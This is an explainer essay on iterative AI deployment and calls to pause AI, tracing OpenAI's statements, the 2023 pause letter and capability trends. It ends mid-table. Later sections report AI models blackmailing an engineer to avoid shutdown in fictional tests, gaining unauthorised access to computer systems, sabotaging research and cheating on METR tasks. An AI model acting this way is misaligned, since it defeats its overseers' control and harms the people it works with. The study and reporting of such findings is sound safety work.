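# Iterative deployment as an argument against pausing AI

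## What iterative deployment is, and what a pause would stop

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has adopted it as a principle, and defenders of the practice use it to argue against pausing AI development. They say that engineers and society learn to handle AI by using it, so a pause would cut off the lessons and leave the world less prepared for stronger systems. Those who want a pause answer that companies are building machines nobody understands or can reliably control, and that they should stop until they know more. Both sides are mainly concerned with frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train systems at or near the highest level of capability. How much learning a pause would prevent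 depends on which steps in making and releasing a system it would stop.

### How developers make and release a system

Developers create a modern AI model by running a training process in which the model picks up patterns from examples, rather than by writing it line by line like ordinary software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides that process and what follows it into stages.

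Pre-training is the stage that uses the most computing power. The developer feeds the model text from across the internet, often with images and audio, and has it predict what comes next. After a wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that contains broad information but is not tailored to any particular task.

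In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. People judge some of the outputs, and a program can check answers in mathematics and coding. Much of alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, happens at this stage.

Developers alternate between post-training and testing. The testing includes pre-deployment evaluation, which checks for bad behaviour and dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers. OpenAI ties these checks to its Preparedness Framework, its published rules on which safeguards a system needs at each level of dangerous capability. Developers also build the rest of the product, including the chat window and the filters that block harmful requests. The time between the end of training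 and the launch can exceed six months, as it did with GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023).

A company's own staff often use a system before the public can, a stage known as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Outsiders see little of this internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts it with public use, where visible problems often lead a company to make fixes.

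The developer then widens access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access (people use the model on the developer's own servers) among the options. The developer monitors use and, when something goes wrong, retrains the model or changes its filters. It can also withdraw the system or restore an earlier version (rollback).

OpenAI describes a small version of this loop in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). That year, it gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, saw the model do unwanted things that the company's evaluations had missed, and suspended access. It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and restored limited access.

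### What sets iterative deployment apart

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from March 2025, says iterative deployment is meant to improve understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit from AI. These purposes rest on OpenAI's view that artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person, will be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Work on each system would then be practice for the next. OpenAI had previously expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden leap.

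OpenAI also seems to count internal use as iterative deployment, since it drew a lesson about iterative deployment from the 2026 episode, when only its own staff had access to the model. This looser usage matters because a company can learn from internal use how a model fails, but society gets no practice with it.

In a staged release, a developer releases a single system in steps, with checks between them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the standard example. In 2019 OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. A developer can combine staged release with iterative deployment by releasing each model in a series in stages. The checks only help if the developer can keep access limited between steps. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator,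 Stable Diffusion, in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after the first step.

In a 2025 post, OpenAI attributed its cautious release of GPT-2 to the sudden-leap view and treated that caution as out of proportion to the model's apparent power. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, accused it of rewriting its history. He also thought the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That worry is fair for iterative deployment in general, because a company can release systems one after another and learn from them while requiring either a lot of evidence or very little before each release.

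When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run it. Solaiman notes that outside researchers can then study the model more closely, but misuse becomes hard to track and users can more easily disable the safety controls. A company could publish a series of such models and learn something from each, but it could not take any of them back and would lose most of its ability to monitor their use.

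Ordinary software firms also release a product, see where it fails and patch it, but patching a trained model works differently. A software engineer can usually find the faulty lines of code and rewrite them. A trained model has no such lines, so the developer trains against the bad behaviour or filters it out, then tests whether the change worked. The next generation may come from a new training run, in which case the fix may not carry over.

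### The letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be verifiable and include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter also quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

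The open letter proposed work for the six-month pause. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would work on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. Developers would also help governments set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, label AI-generated content, settle liability for harm and fund safety research. The institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance work would take longer than six months, and said its main hope was that companies would stop racing and start coordinating.

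The letter does not define a measure of "more powerful". The FAQ suggests using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also names the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and engineers at DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio signed too, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by his institute, Mila. He and Russell had advised the Future of Life Institute's staff on the drafting. The number of signatures later reached 31,810. Some early names were false, and some genuine signatories had reservations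 about the text.

### Four proposals, one word

*Pause For Thought* reports that participants in a 2023 debate, all of whom thought AI was dangerous, could not agree on what they meant by "pause". People use the word for at least four proposals and confuse them with each other.

A halt to training stops developers from making stronger systems but doesn't affect existing ones. The 2023 letter calls for such a halt. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a longer one. Its supporters want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

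A halt to release would let companies keep training models but not offer them to the public. In the week of the 2023 letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing, gives limits on deploying language models without limits on training them as an example of "totally mis-aimed regulation". One reason to think so is that the strongest systems would accumulate inside the companies, where staff would use them out of public view.

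A conditional pause begins when a system reaches a stated level of danger, for instance when tests show that it can spread copies of itself, and ends when stated safeguards are in place. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes such a scheme for frontier developers, and notes that the 2023 calls for a moratorium were not tied to tests for dangerous abilities. It also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Part of the appeal is that a month gained late may be worth more than a month gained early, because alignment researchers do better work with advanced models to experiment on. But nobody may know when the next model will be the dangerous one, as *Pause For Thought* also records. Iterative deployment continues as before until the pause is triggered, so a person can consistently support both.

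Pacing, a term from 2026, means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. That July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing development might be necessary so that society had time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would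 confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but still argued for slowing down.

### A six-month halt at GPT-4

If every laboratory had followed the 2023 letter from the end of March to the end of September, GPT-4 would still have been in use throughout, because the institute's proposal exempted systems already on the market. It also exempted most AI research.

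Much of the learning would therefore have continued. OpenAI would still have seen how people misused GPT-4 and where it failed, and could have changed its filters or training and observed the results. Outside researchers could have kept testing it. Schools and employers would have had six more months to get used to it, and legislators would have had six months to write rules without having to keep up with more powerful models.

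All work that needs a system stronger than GPT-4 would have stopped. Nobody would have learned which abilities appear in stronger systems, whether safety training that worked on GPT-4 still works on them, or how people use them.

The public might not have noticed a six-month pause while it was happening, because OpenAI had spent longer than that between finishing GPT-4's training and launching it. *Pause For Thought* reports a common view that companies already needed more than six months to prepare before training their next big model. If that was right, the pause would have delayed very little. If a company was about to start a training run, its users would have noticed the delay only when its next system arrived late.

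A halt to release would have cut elsewhere:

| Kind of learning | Halt to training | Halt to release |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and misuse of systems already public | continues | continues |
| Public adjustment to those systems | continues | continues |
| How a newly trained, stronger system behaves inside the company | stops | continues |
| How a stronger system behaves in public use | stops, once companies have released what they had already trained | stops |
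| Public adjustment to stronger systems | stops, with the same delay | stops |

Pacing would let every activity in the table continue, but stronger systems would arrive more slowly. A conditional pause would change nothing until its trigger was met, and would then work like whichever type of halt its designers had chosen.

It has become harder to tell a new AI system from an old one since 2023. In 2023, gains came largely from bigger initial training runs, which a limit on computation can restrict. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. The letter does not make clear whether an improved GPT-4 would have counted as "more powerful than GPT-4" if OpenAI had spent the six months on further reinforcement learning and made it markedly better at programming. The same wording today, with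 a threshold set on initial training runs, would let more of the learning and growth in ability continue than in 2023.

Opponents of a pause believe that lessons from one system carry over to the next, since otherwise releasing GPT-4's successor would teach developers little about the system after that. But if lessons do carry over, six more months with GPT-4 would also have taught developers something about its successor, which is awkward for the case against pausing. An opponent could answer that developers eventually have little left to learn from an old system, because its users find most of the failures early on and only a stronger system brings new kinds.

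## How OpenAI and other developers have made the argument

OpenAI has often explained why it releases systems one after another, but it has seldom presented this explanation as an argument against a pause. In most of its statements, the company describes what it learns from releases and leaves readers to infer what would be lost in a pause. Sam Altman rejected a six-month pause on other grounds when a senator asked him about the 2023 letter. Readers have to piece together OpenAI's full case against pausing from texts written for different purposes, the earliest of which concern a model that the company was reluctant to release.

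### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write a coherent page, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI explained in the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. It published a much smaller version instead. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

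OpenAI announced its plan for a staged release only in an update that May. It wanted people to have time to assess each model, discuss what it meant for society and judge the effects before the next stage. OpenAI also gave partners in AI and security research early access to the larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
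| February | 124 million | It feared misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Misuse was a greater risk than with the smallest model, but many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The partners' research gave OpenAI some reason for caution. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Software for detecting machine-written text was right a little over 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9%.

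OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2 on 5 November, according to Synced (2019). By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But Cornell researchers had asked readers to rate the credibility of its text out of ten, and the full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. The company was already using what it knew about one model to judge the next, though in this case the two models differed only in size and it could test both.

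The report of no strong evidence of misuse carries limited weight, because OpenAI could not monitor how people used the weights after it published them, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Other developers had also released larger models since August, so people could already get similar models elsewhere. OpenAI finished the sequence partly to give others a complete example of a staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the stages and the research partnerships worth repeating.

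OpenAI had in effect halted the release of one model for nine months so that people could prepare for it, and none of this was an argument against a pause.

### A method, and then a view of the future

In June 2020 OpenAI began to let outside developers build on GPT-3 through an API. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could see misuse and cut people off. It described what it had learned in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a post by Miles Brundage and seven other staff members. The post describes a routine of assessing risks before release, starting with few users, running small trials of new uses, monitoring what people do and reviewing incidents afterwards.

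The paper said that deployment had taught OpenAI far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, partly because the misuse it met was often not the kind it had feared. This is a strong statement of the case for learning from release, but it doesn't address pausing. A footnote added that other developers need not adopt the same approach and that some models would benefit more than others from study before release. The paper also predicted that stronger systems would often need more time for evaluation and alignment, at the cost of immediate profit.

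In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI argued that the world should reach artificial general intelligence gradually. It said that releasing weaker versions first would reduce the number of situations in which people had only one chance to get something right. It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning "in a vacuum" very difficult. OpenAI also argued that if people encountered the technology early, they could adapt the economy, write regulation and decide what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

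Opponents of a pause can draw most of their argument from that passage, but OpenAI itself did not go as far. It wrote that stopping AI development forever was neither possible nor desirable, which does not rule out a temporary halt. It also thought that a slower approach to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe, and that coordination among developers to slow down "at critical junctures" would probably be important. Even if the technical problems did not require slowing down, it added, society might need the time to adapt.

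OpenAI also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and thought that developers of the most advanced systems might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power. It promised to significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms began to outweigh the benefits. The company therefore used society's need for time to justify both releasing weak systems early and slowing down later. It did not say how anyone would recognise a critical juncture, and the people who signed the March letter thought they were already at one.

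OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* on 5 April 2023, two weeks after the date on the letter. SiliconANGLE's *Amid ‘hallucinations,’ OpenAI details how it’s striving to improve the accuracy* (2023) noted that President Biden had called on AI developers to take responsibility for safety a few hours before, which may have prompted the post. The post did not mention the letter, but it can easily be read as a reply to it. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It called learning from real use a critical part of making systems safer over time, and said that society must have time to adjust to increasingly capable AI.

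The letter's signatories could have agreed with that last sentence, since both sides wanted society to have time. OpenAI thought people would use the time better if they had access to the systems, and it said early release had drawn more people into the debate about AI. It also granted that developers might sometimes need longer than the six months it had spent on GPT-4, and called for effective global governance so that "no one cuts corners to get ahead".

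### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Altman repeated most of this in his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He added as evidence that public discussion of AI had advanced dramatically since OpenAI launched ChatGPT the previous November. More advanced discussion is a step towards adjustment, but schools, courts and legislatures could have discussed AI without being any better prepared for the next system.

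Altman made the argument more sharply in speech, when Senator Chris Coons asked him whether giving a model a set of written values would be more effective than training it on examples of harmful content. Altman said he wanted to begin with "why we deploy at all", and Coons eventually had to bring him back to the question. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman argues that people and institutions, including the senators, needed time to understand the technology and work out what rules it required. OpenAI therefore wanted them to gain experience with AI systems while these were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect". He said he knew of no other way in the history of technology on this scale to reach a very good outcome, and that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once "would not go well".

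Altman was comparing gradual release with secret development, not with a pause. If every developer stopped training, there would be no powerful new system to keep secret. His warning would apply if companies stopped releasing systems but kept building them, because the public would later encounter all at once what they had built in the meantime. It would also apply if some developers ignored a halt to training.

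Senator Josh Hawley asked about a pause later in the hearing. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. He objected to the pause the letter proposed, calling it a "calendar-clock pause", and asked whether everyone would pause for another six months when the first six ended. He thought audits, tests by experts who try to make a model misbehave, and safety standards that developers must meet before training mattered more than a date. But he expected that OpenAI would at times find something it did not understand and would "really need to take a pause". Earlier he had asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable systems, so companies would not have been alone in judging whether a pause was needed.

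The psychologist Gary Marcus had signed the letter, but told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to halt deployment on a very large scale until someone outside the company had reviewed the case for a system's safety. He suggested that a developer could release a system to one million or ten million people and find the risks before it reached a hundred million. This is close to iterative deployment with a limit on the number of users.

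IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, said she would rather use the time to prioritise ethics and responsible technology. When Hawley asked whether a pause would help with that, she said she was not sure how practical one would be. Senator Richard Blumenthal worried that adversaries would carry on during a pause, and Senator Cory Booker said nobody was pausing. Marcus agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic, and said he had signed the letter calling for one to draw attention to the problems.

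In this exchange, the witnesses and senators objected that a pause would be arbitrary in length, impractical and open to exploitation by rivals. Nobody told Hawley that a pause would stop society from learning. Altman had argued at the same hearing for learning through release and against the letter, but he did not connect the two arguments.

### From observed misuse to forecasts

Aleksander Mądry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, described iterative deployment to a Senate forum on 6 December 2023 as the "careful deployment of successively more powerful AI systems" (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). He said it let the company learn from "observed risk and misuse" and let society understand and prepare for AI as it evolved.

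Mądry did not discuss a pause either. Most of his statement was about catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or models that act on their own, and for these he described a different approach. His team would forecast how dangerous abilities were likely to grow, so that OpenAI could build protections in advance, and would set thresholds at which the company had to change how it developed or deployed a system. This is fairly clearly because nobody wants to learn about biological weapons risks by observing misuse. His statement therefore supports learning from release for ordinary failures but implies that this is not enough for the worst ones.

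OpenAI gave iterative deployment its most theoretical defence in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The document builds on the company's newer view that AI advances through a series of systems rather than in a sudden leap. On that view, OpenAI wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". As an example, it said that people who expected a sudden leap had thought the launch of ChatGPT harmful, while those who expected a series of systems had seen it as a chance to learn.

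The sentence about deployment is the closest OpenAI came to saying that a pause would be bad for safety, but it did not mention a pause. OpenAI also qualified its view, saying that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release things the model had made without releasing the model itself. Under the last option, staff would still learn something from the model, but the public would get little practice with it.

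### The quarrel over GPT-2

Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, liked most of the same post but rejected its claim that the caution over GPT-2 came from a belief in a sudden leap. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had shared lessons at each step. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

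The wording of the disputed sentence seems to have changed soon after publication. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which believing in a leap leads to "a level of caution disproportionate to" the apparent power of current systems. By 7 March, when Nolan's article appeared, the phrase was "outsized caution", and the sentence described such caution as a source of safety lessons. The newer version is less critical of the people who made the decision in 2019, but it still links their decision to a belief in sudden progress.

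OpenAI's 2019 posts support Brundage's account of its motive. The company wrote about fake news, impersonation and spam, all possible misuses of GPT-2 itself, and gave no hint that it was practicing for a sudden leap in AI capabilities. His "100%" is harder to defend. The February announcement gave no schedule for releasing larger models, and OpenAI set out the stages only in May. OpenAI also ended the sequence by publishing the full weights, whereas by 2023 it valued keeping its best models on its own servers.

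Altman gave a third account in April 2026, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He recalled that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights because it was not sure how they would affect society. "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry", he wrote, but it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he called one of the most important things the company had figured out. Altman therefore agreed with Brundage that the practice grew out of GPT-2, whereas the 2025 post had separated the two. He agreed with the post that the worry had been misplaced, but he gave the motive as uncertainty about the effects rather than belief in a leap.

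Brundage had already answered that last point. He conceded that an immediate full release would probably have turned out fine, but asked what evidence anyone had in 2019 that the caution was disproportionate. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears. Thezvi argued similarly that the purpose of releasing a model in steps was to test whether it was harmless "while still being able to turn the damn thing off".

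The disagreement over GPT-2 matters to the debate about pausing because it affects how people view caution about later models. People who think the worry was misplaced will be inclined to discount the next warning about an unreleased system, while those who think it was reasonable will regard holding a model back for study as part of iterative deployment. Brundage feared that OpenAI was moving towards discounting such warnings and would "just keep shipping". One model that proved mostly harmless is poor evidence for either view, particularly as GPT-2 was far weaker than the systems now under debate.

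Altman's 2026 text does not fit the first habit neatly. In a passage about how much freedom to give users, he wrote that OpenAI would err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence came in. He also wrote that society needs to encounter each new level of AI gradually, but that this is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expected periods when developers and governments would have to make sure that they had solved serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This reads like a conditional pause, which Altman had told the Senate three years earlier might be needed.

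### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, two weeks before the date on the pause letter, made a related argument focused on research. It said that researchers need strong models to study because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and because some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic admitted that safety research on the strongest models could speed up the arrival of dangerous ones.

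That argument does not depend on the public using the models. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to customers. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Most of Anthropic's research plan would survive a halt to releases, though the company would lose the income that pays for it. If training stopped, Anthropic would not have the stronger models it wanted to study.

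Google DeepMind's version of the argument relied on continuous progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumed that general ability would not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that developers put in, and concluded that the company could test its safety methods step by step as models improved. Progress could still be fast under this assumption. If AI itself began to speed up research, capability could rise smoothly relative to effort but very quickly in calendar time, leaving people little time between steps. This version supports experiments on successive systems, and most of those experiments could take place inside the company.

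Microsoft's argument was the closest to OpenAI's. In February 2023, a week after opening a chatbot in its search engine Bing to testers, Microsoft reported that long conversations could make the chatbot repetitive or easy to provoke. The company said that it could not have developed such a product in the laboratory alone and needed people to use it. At the Senate hearing, Marcus said that he would have temporarily withdrawn the chatbot, known as Sydney, after it advised a journalist to get a divorce. He said that Microsoft's decision to leave it running led him to turn from technical questions to policy. He and Microsoft agreed that release had exposed a fault, but disagreed about whether a company should keep a system public while repairing it.

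### The argument in five claims

No developer has published the case against pausing as a chain of premises. The version below is reconstructed from the statements above, and OpenAI did not word it this way or divide it into five claims.

1. Continuity: each system is close enough to the next for lessons to carry over. OpenAI stated this most directly in 2025, while warning that such lessons are not definitive. Google DeepMind made a similar assumption.
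2. Discovery: real use reveals failures that testing before release misses. This claim has the most support in the texts. OpenAI made it from experience in 2022 and OpenAI as a general principle in April 2023. Mądry repeated it, and Microsoft argued the same about its chatbot.
3. Adaptation: people and institutions adjust to AI by living with it, and do so in time. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that a gradual transition allows this, and Altman repeated in 2026 that society must contend with each level of AI in turn. Their reasons mostly concern the first half of the claim. For the second half, Altman offered the Senate Judiciary Committee an analogy: people were fooled by edited photographs for a while and then quickly learned to doubt them. He added that AI would be like that "but on steroids".
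4. Correction: failures that appear after release are small enough to repair. OpenAI relied on this when it spoke of low stakes and of systems that were still weak, and Altman when he promised that the company would "learn quickly and course-correct". Nobody defended it at length. In its 2025 post OpenAI included an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms, so it did not hold that the claim would be true of every future system.
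5. Comparison: a pause would lose these gains and bring no equal ones. The nearest thing to a source is Altman's doubt, before the Senate Judiciary Committee, about what anyone would do when six months were up. None of the developers' statements compares what people would learn during a pause with what they would learn without one.

The conclusion is that a pause would leave the world less prepared for stronger AI than continued release would.

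The first four claims support releasing systems in sequence: use exposes failures, developers can repair them, the lessons help with the next system, and the public gets practice in the meantime. Only the comparison claim makes this an argument against pausing. Someone could accept the other four and still want a pause, for instance because they expect researchers to learn more from a year with today's models than from a year of rushing to keep up with new ones.

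Anthropic's 2023 argument depends on a different second claim, that studying strong models reveals problems weaker models don't have. It doesn't depend on the public adapting to AI, because the models can be studied without involving the public. It gives a reason to oppose halting training, but no comparable reason to oppose halting release.

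## Do lessons from one system carry over to the next?

OpenAI based its 2025 defence of deployment on the claim that AI progress is "continuous", advancing through a series of systems. It contrasted this with a "discontinuous" world, where developers can prepare for a sudden leap only by treating weak systems with great caution.

OpenAI's conclusion that deployment helps safety depends on AI progress being continuous, without sudden jumps in ability. Suppose a company learns from millions of users how model A fails, and fixes it. If model B is a somewhat more skilled version of A, much of the safety work for B is already done. If B can do things that A could not do at all, the lessons from A are worth little for making B safe, so less would be lost if a pause interrupted them.

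OpenAI's warning that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive" covers new training methods as well as new models. When it wrote this, the company was changing its training methods to build models that reason in writing before they answer, which it called a new paradigm. It also said it needed alignment methods that "improve rather than break" as AI becomes more intelligent, which implies that not every method carries over.

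Progress could be continuous in the sense that measured ability rises without jumps, new systems fail in familiar ways, or safety methods keep working. Steady growth in ability is weak evidence for the other two. For instance, people who check a model's work can catch its errors until the work becomes too hard for them to follow, which could happen between two models with only slightly different test scores.

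### Critics of the continuity claim

Before OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023, Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI. The draft said that deploying weaker versions would "avoid" a situation in which people had only one chance to get things right. Soares replied that such deployments would not help with the one-chance problems he expected. In the published version, OpenAI hoped only to "minimize" such situations.

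Soares expected sharp changes however often companies released their systems. In particular, he did not think continuous deployment would do much to slow or smooth a runaway rise in ability. He also pointed out that researchers can learn from existing systems by studying their inner workings, and thought they had many years of alignment work to catch up on if systems stopped becoming more capable. But he said he was only recording a disagreement about the sharp changes, so his comments give an undecided reader little reason to expect them.

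In his reply to OpenAI's 2025 post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he expected "phase changes", points between models at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He did not expect AI to go overnight from being of little use to improving itself. The worst phase changes would be those where safety methods fail just as failures become more dangerous, and he thought the two would probably coincide because greater ability causes both. Another would come when a process no longer needs any human. If one remaining human step limits how useful AI can be, a small gain in ability that removes this step could have a very large effect.

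He named GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible past examples. A defender of OpenAI could say that this list helps the company, since the world coped with all five. Thezvi answers that AI is growing exponentially, so anyone who waits for visible harm will respond too late. He still supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, with proper precautions, but only if companies used it partly "to figure out when to stop".

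Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time. He said this might not be practical for OpenAI because some of its systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. His objection can be partly tested, because it depends on how much each system differs from the one before it.

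### How steadily ability has grown

The evidence for continuity is strongest for measured ability. The most useful figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs AI agents (models with tools that let them act) on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. An agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours if the curve gives it about an even chance on a task that takes a person two hours. When the agent succeeds, it usually finishes faster than the person.

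These horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would eventually rise even faster. METR first estimated that the horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. By October 2026, the estimate for models since 2023 was a doubling about every 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

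The change surprised at least one careful forecaster. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, which was already somewhat above what the longer trend implied. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, was first estimated at a little under five hours. Taken at face value, that is an increase of about 2.5 times, compared with the 1.5 times that the recent trend would predict.

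Time horizon estimates are rough, so they shouldn't be taken quite at face value. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the usual uncertainty from the choice of tasks at a factor of two in both directions, and notes that other reasonable curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Cheating also inflates the results. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert.

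METR's data therefore support a steady climb over several years, but they are too imprecise to show whether any particular release was a small step. The data are weakest for the most capable models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, and it has published no time horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

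### Familiar failures and new ones

Some failures recur from one model to the next. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in its reports on earlier models, which is good evidence that studying one model shows people what to look for in the next. But Anthropic had not got rid of either problem.

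Failures can also appear when developers put a model to a new use. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the Claude 4 models' failures mainly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user. This had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it did not teach Claude 4 how to behave when using tools on its own.

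A chart of ability would not have revealed that gap. Claude 4's developers had used a method that worked on earlier models in the series, but people were now giving models a different kind of work. Anthropic found the problem in a test, so this case supports studying each new model more than it supports releasing each one to the public.

### When safety training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to repair the fault by training Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had trained the underlying model before publishing the blackmail tests, so that model's training data could not have included descriptions of them.

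| Extra training | Amount of text (millions of tokens, or word fragments) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does not misbehave | 30 | 15% |
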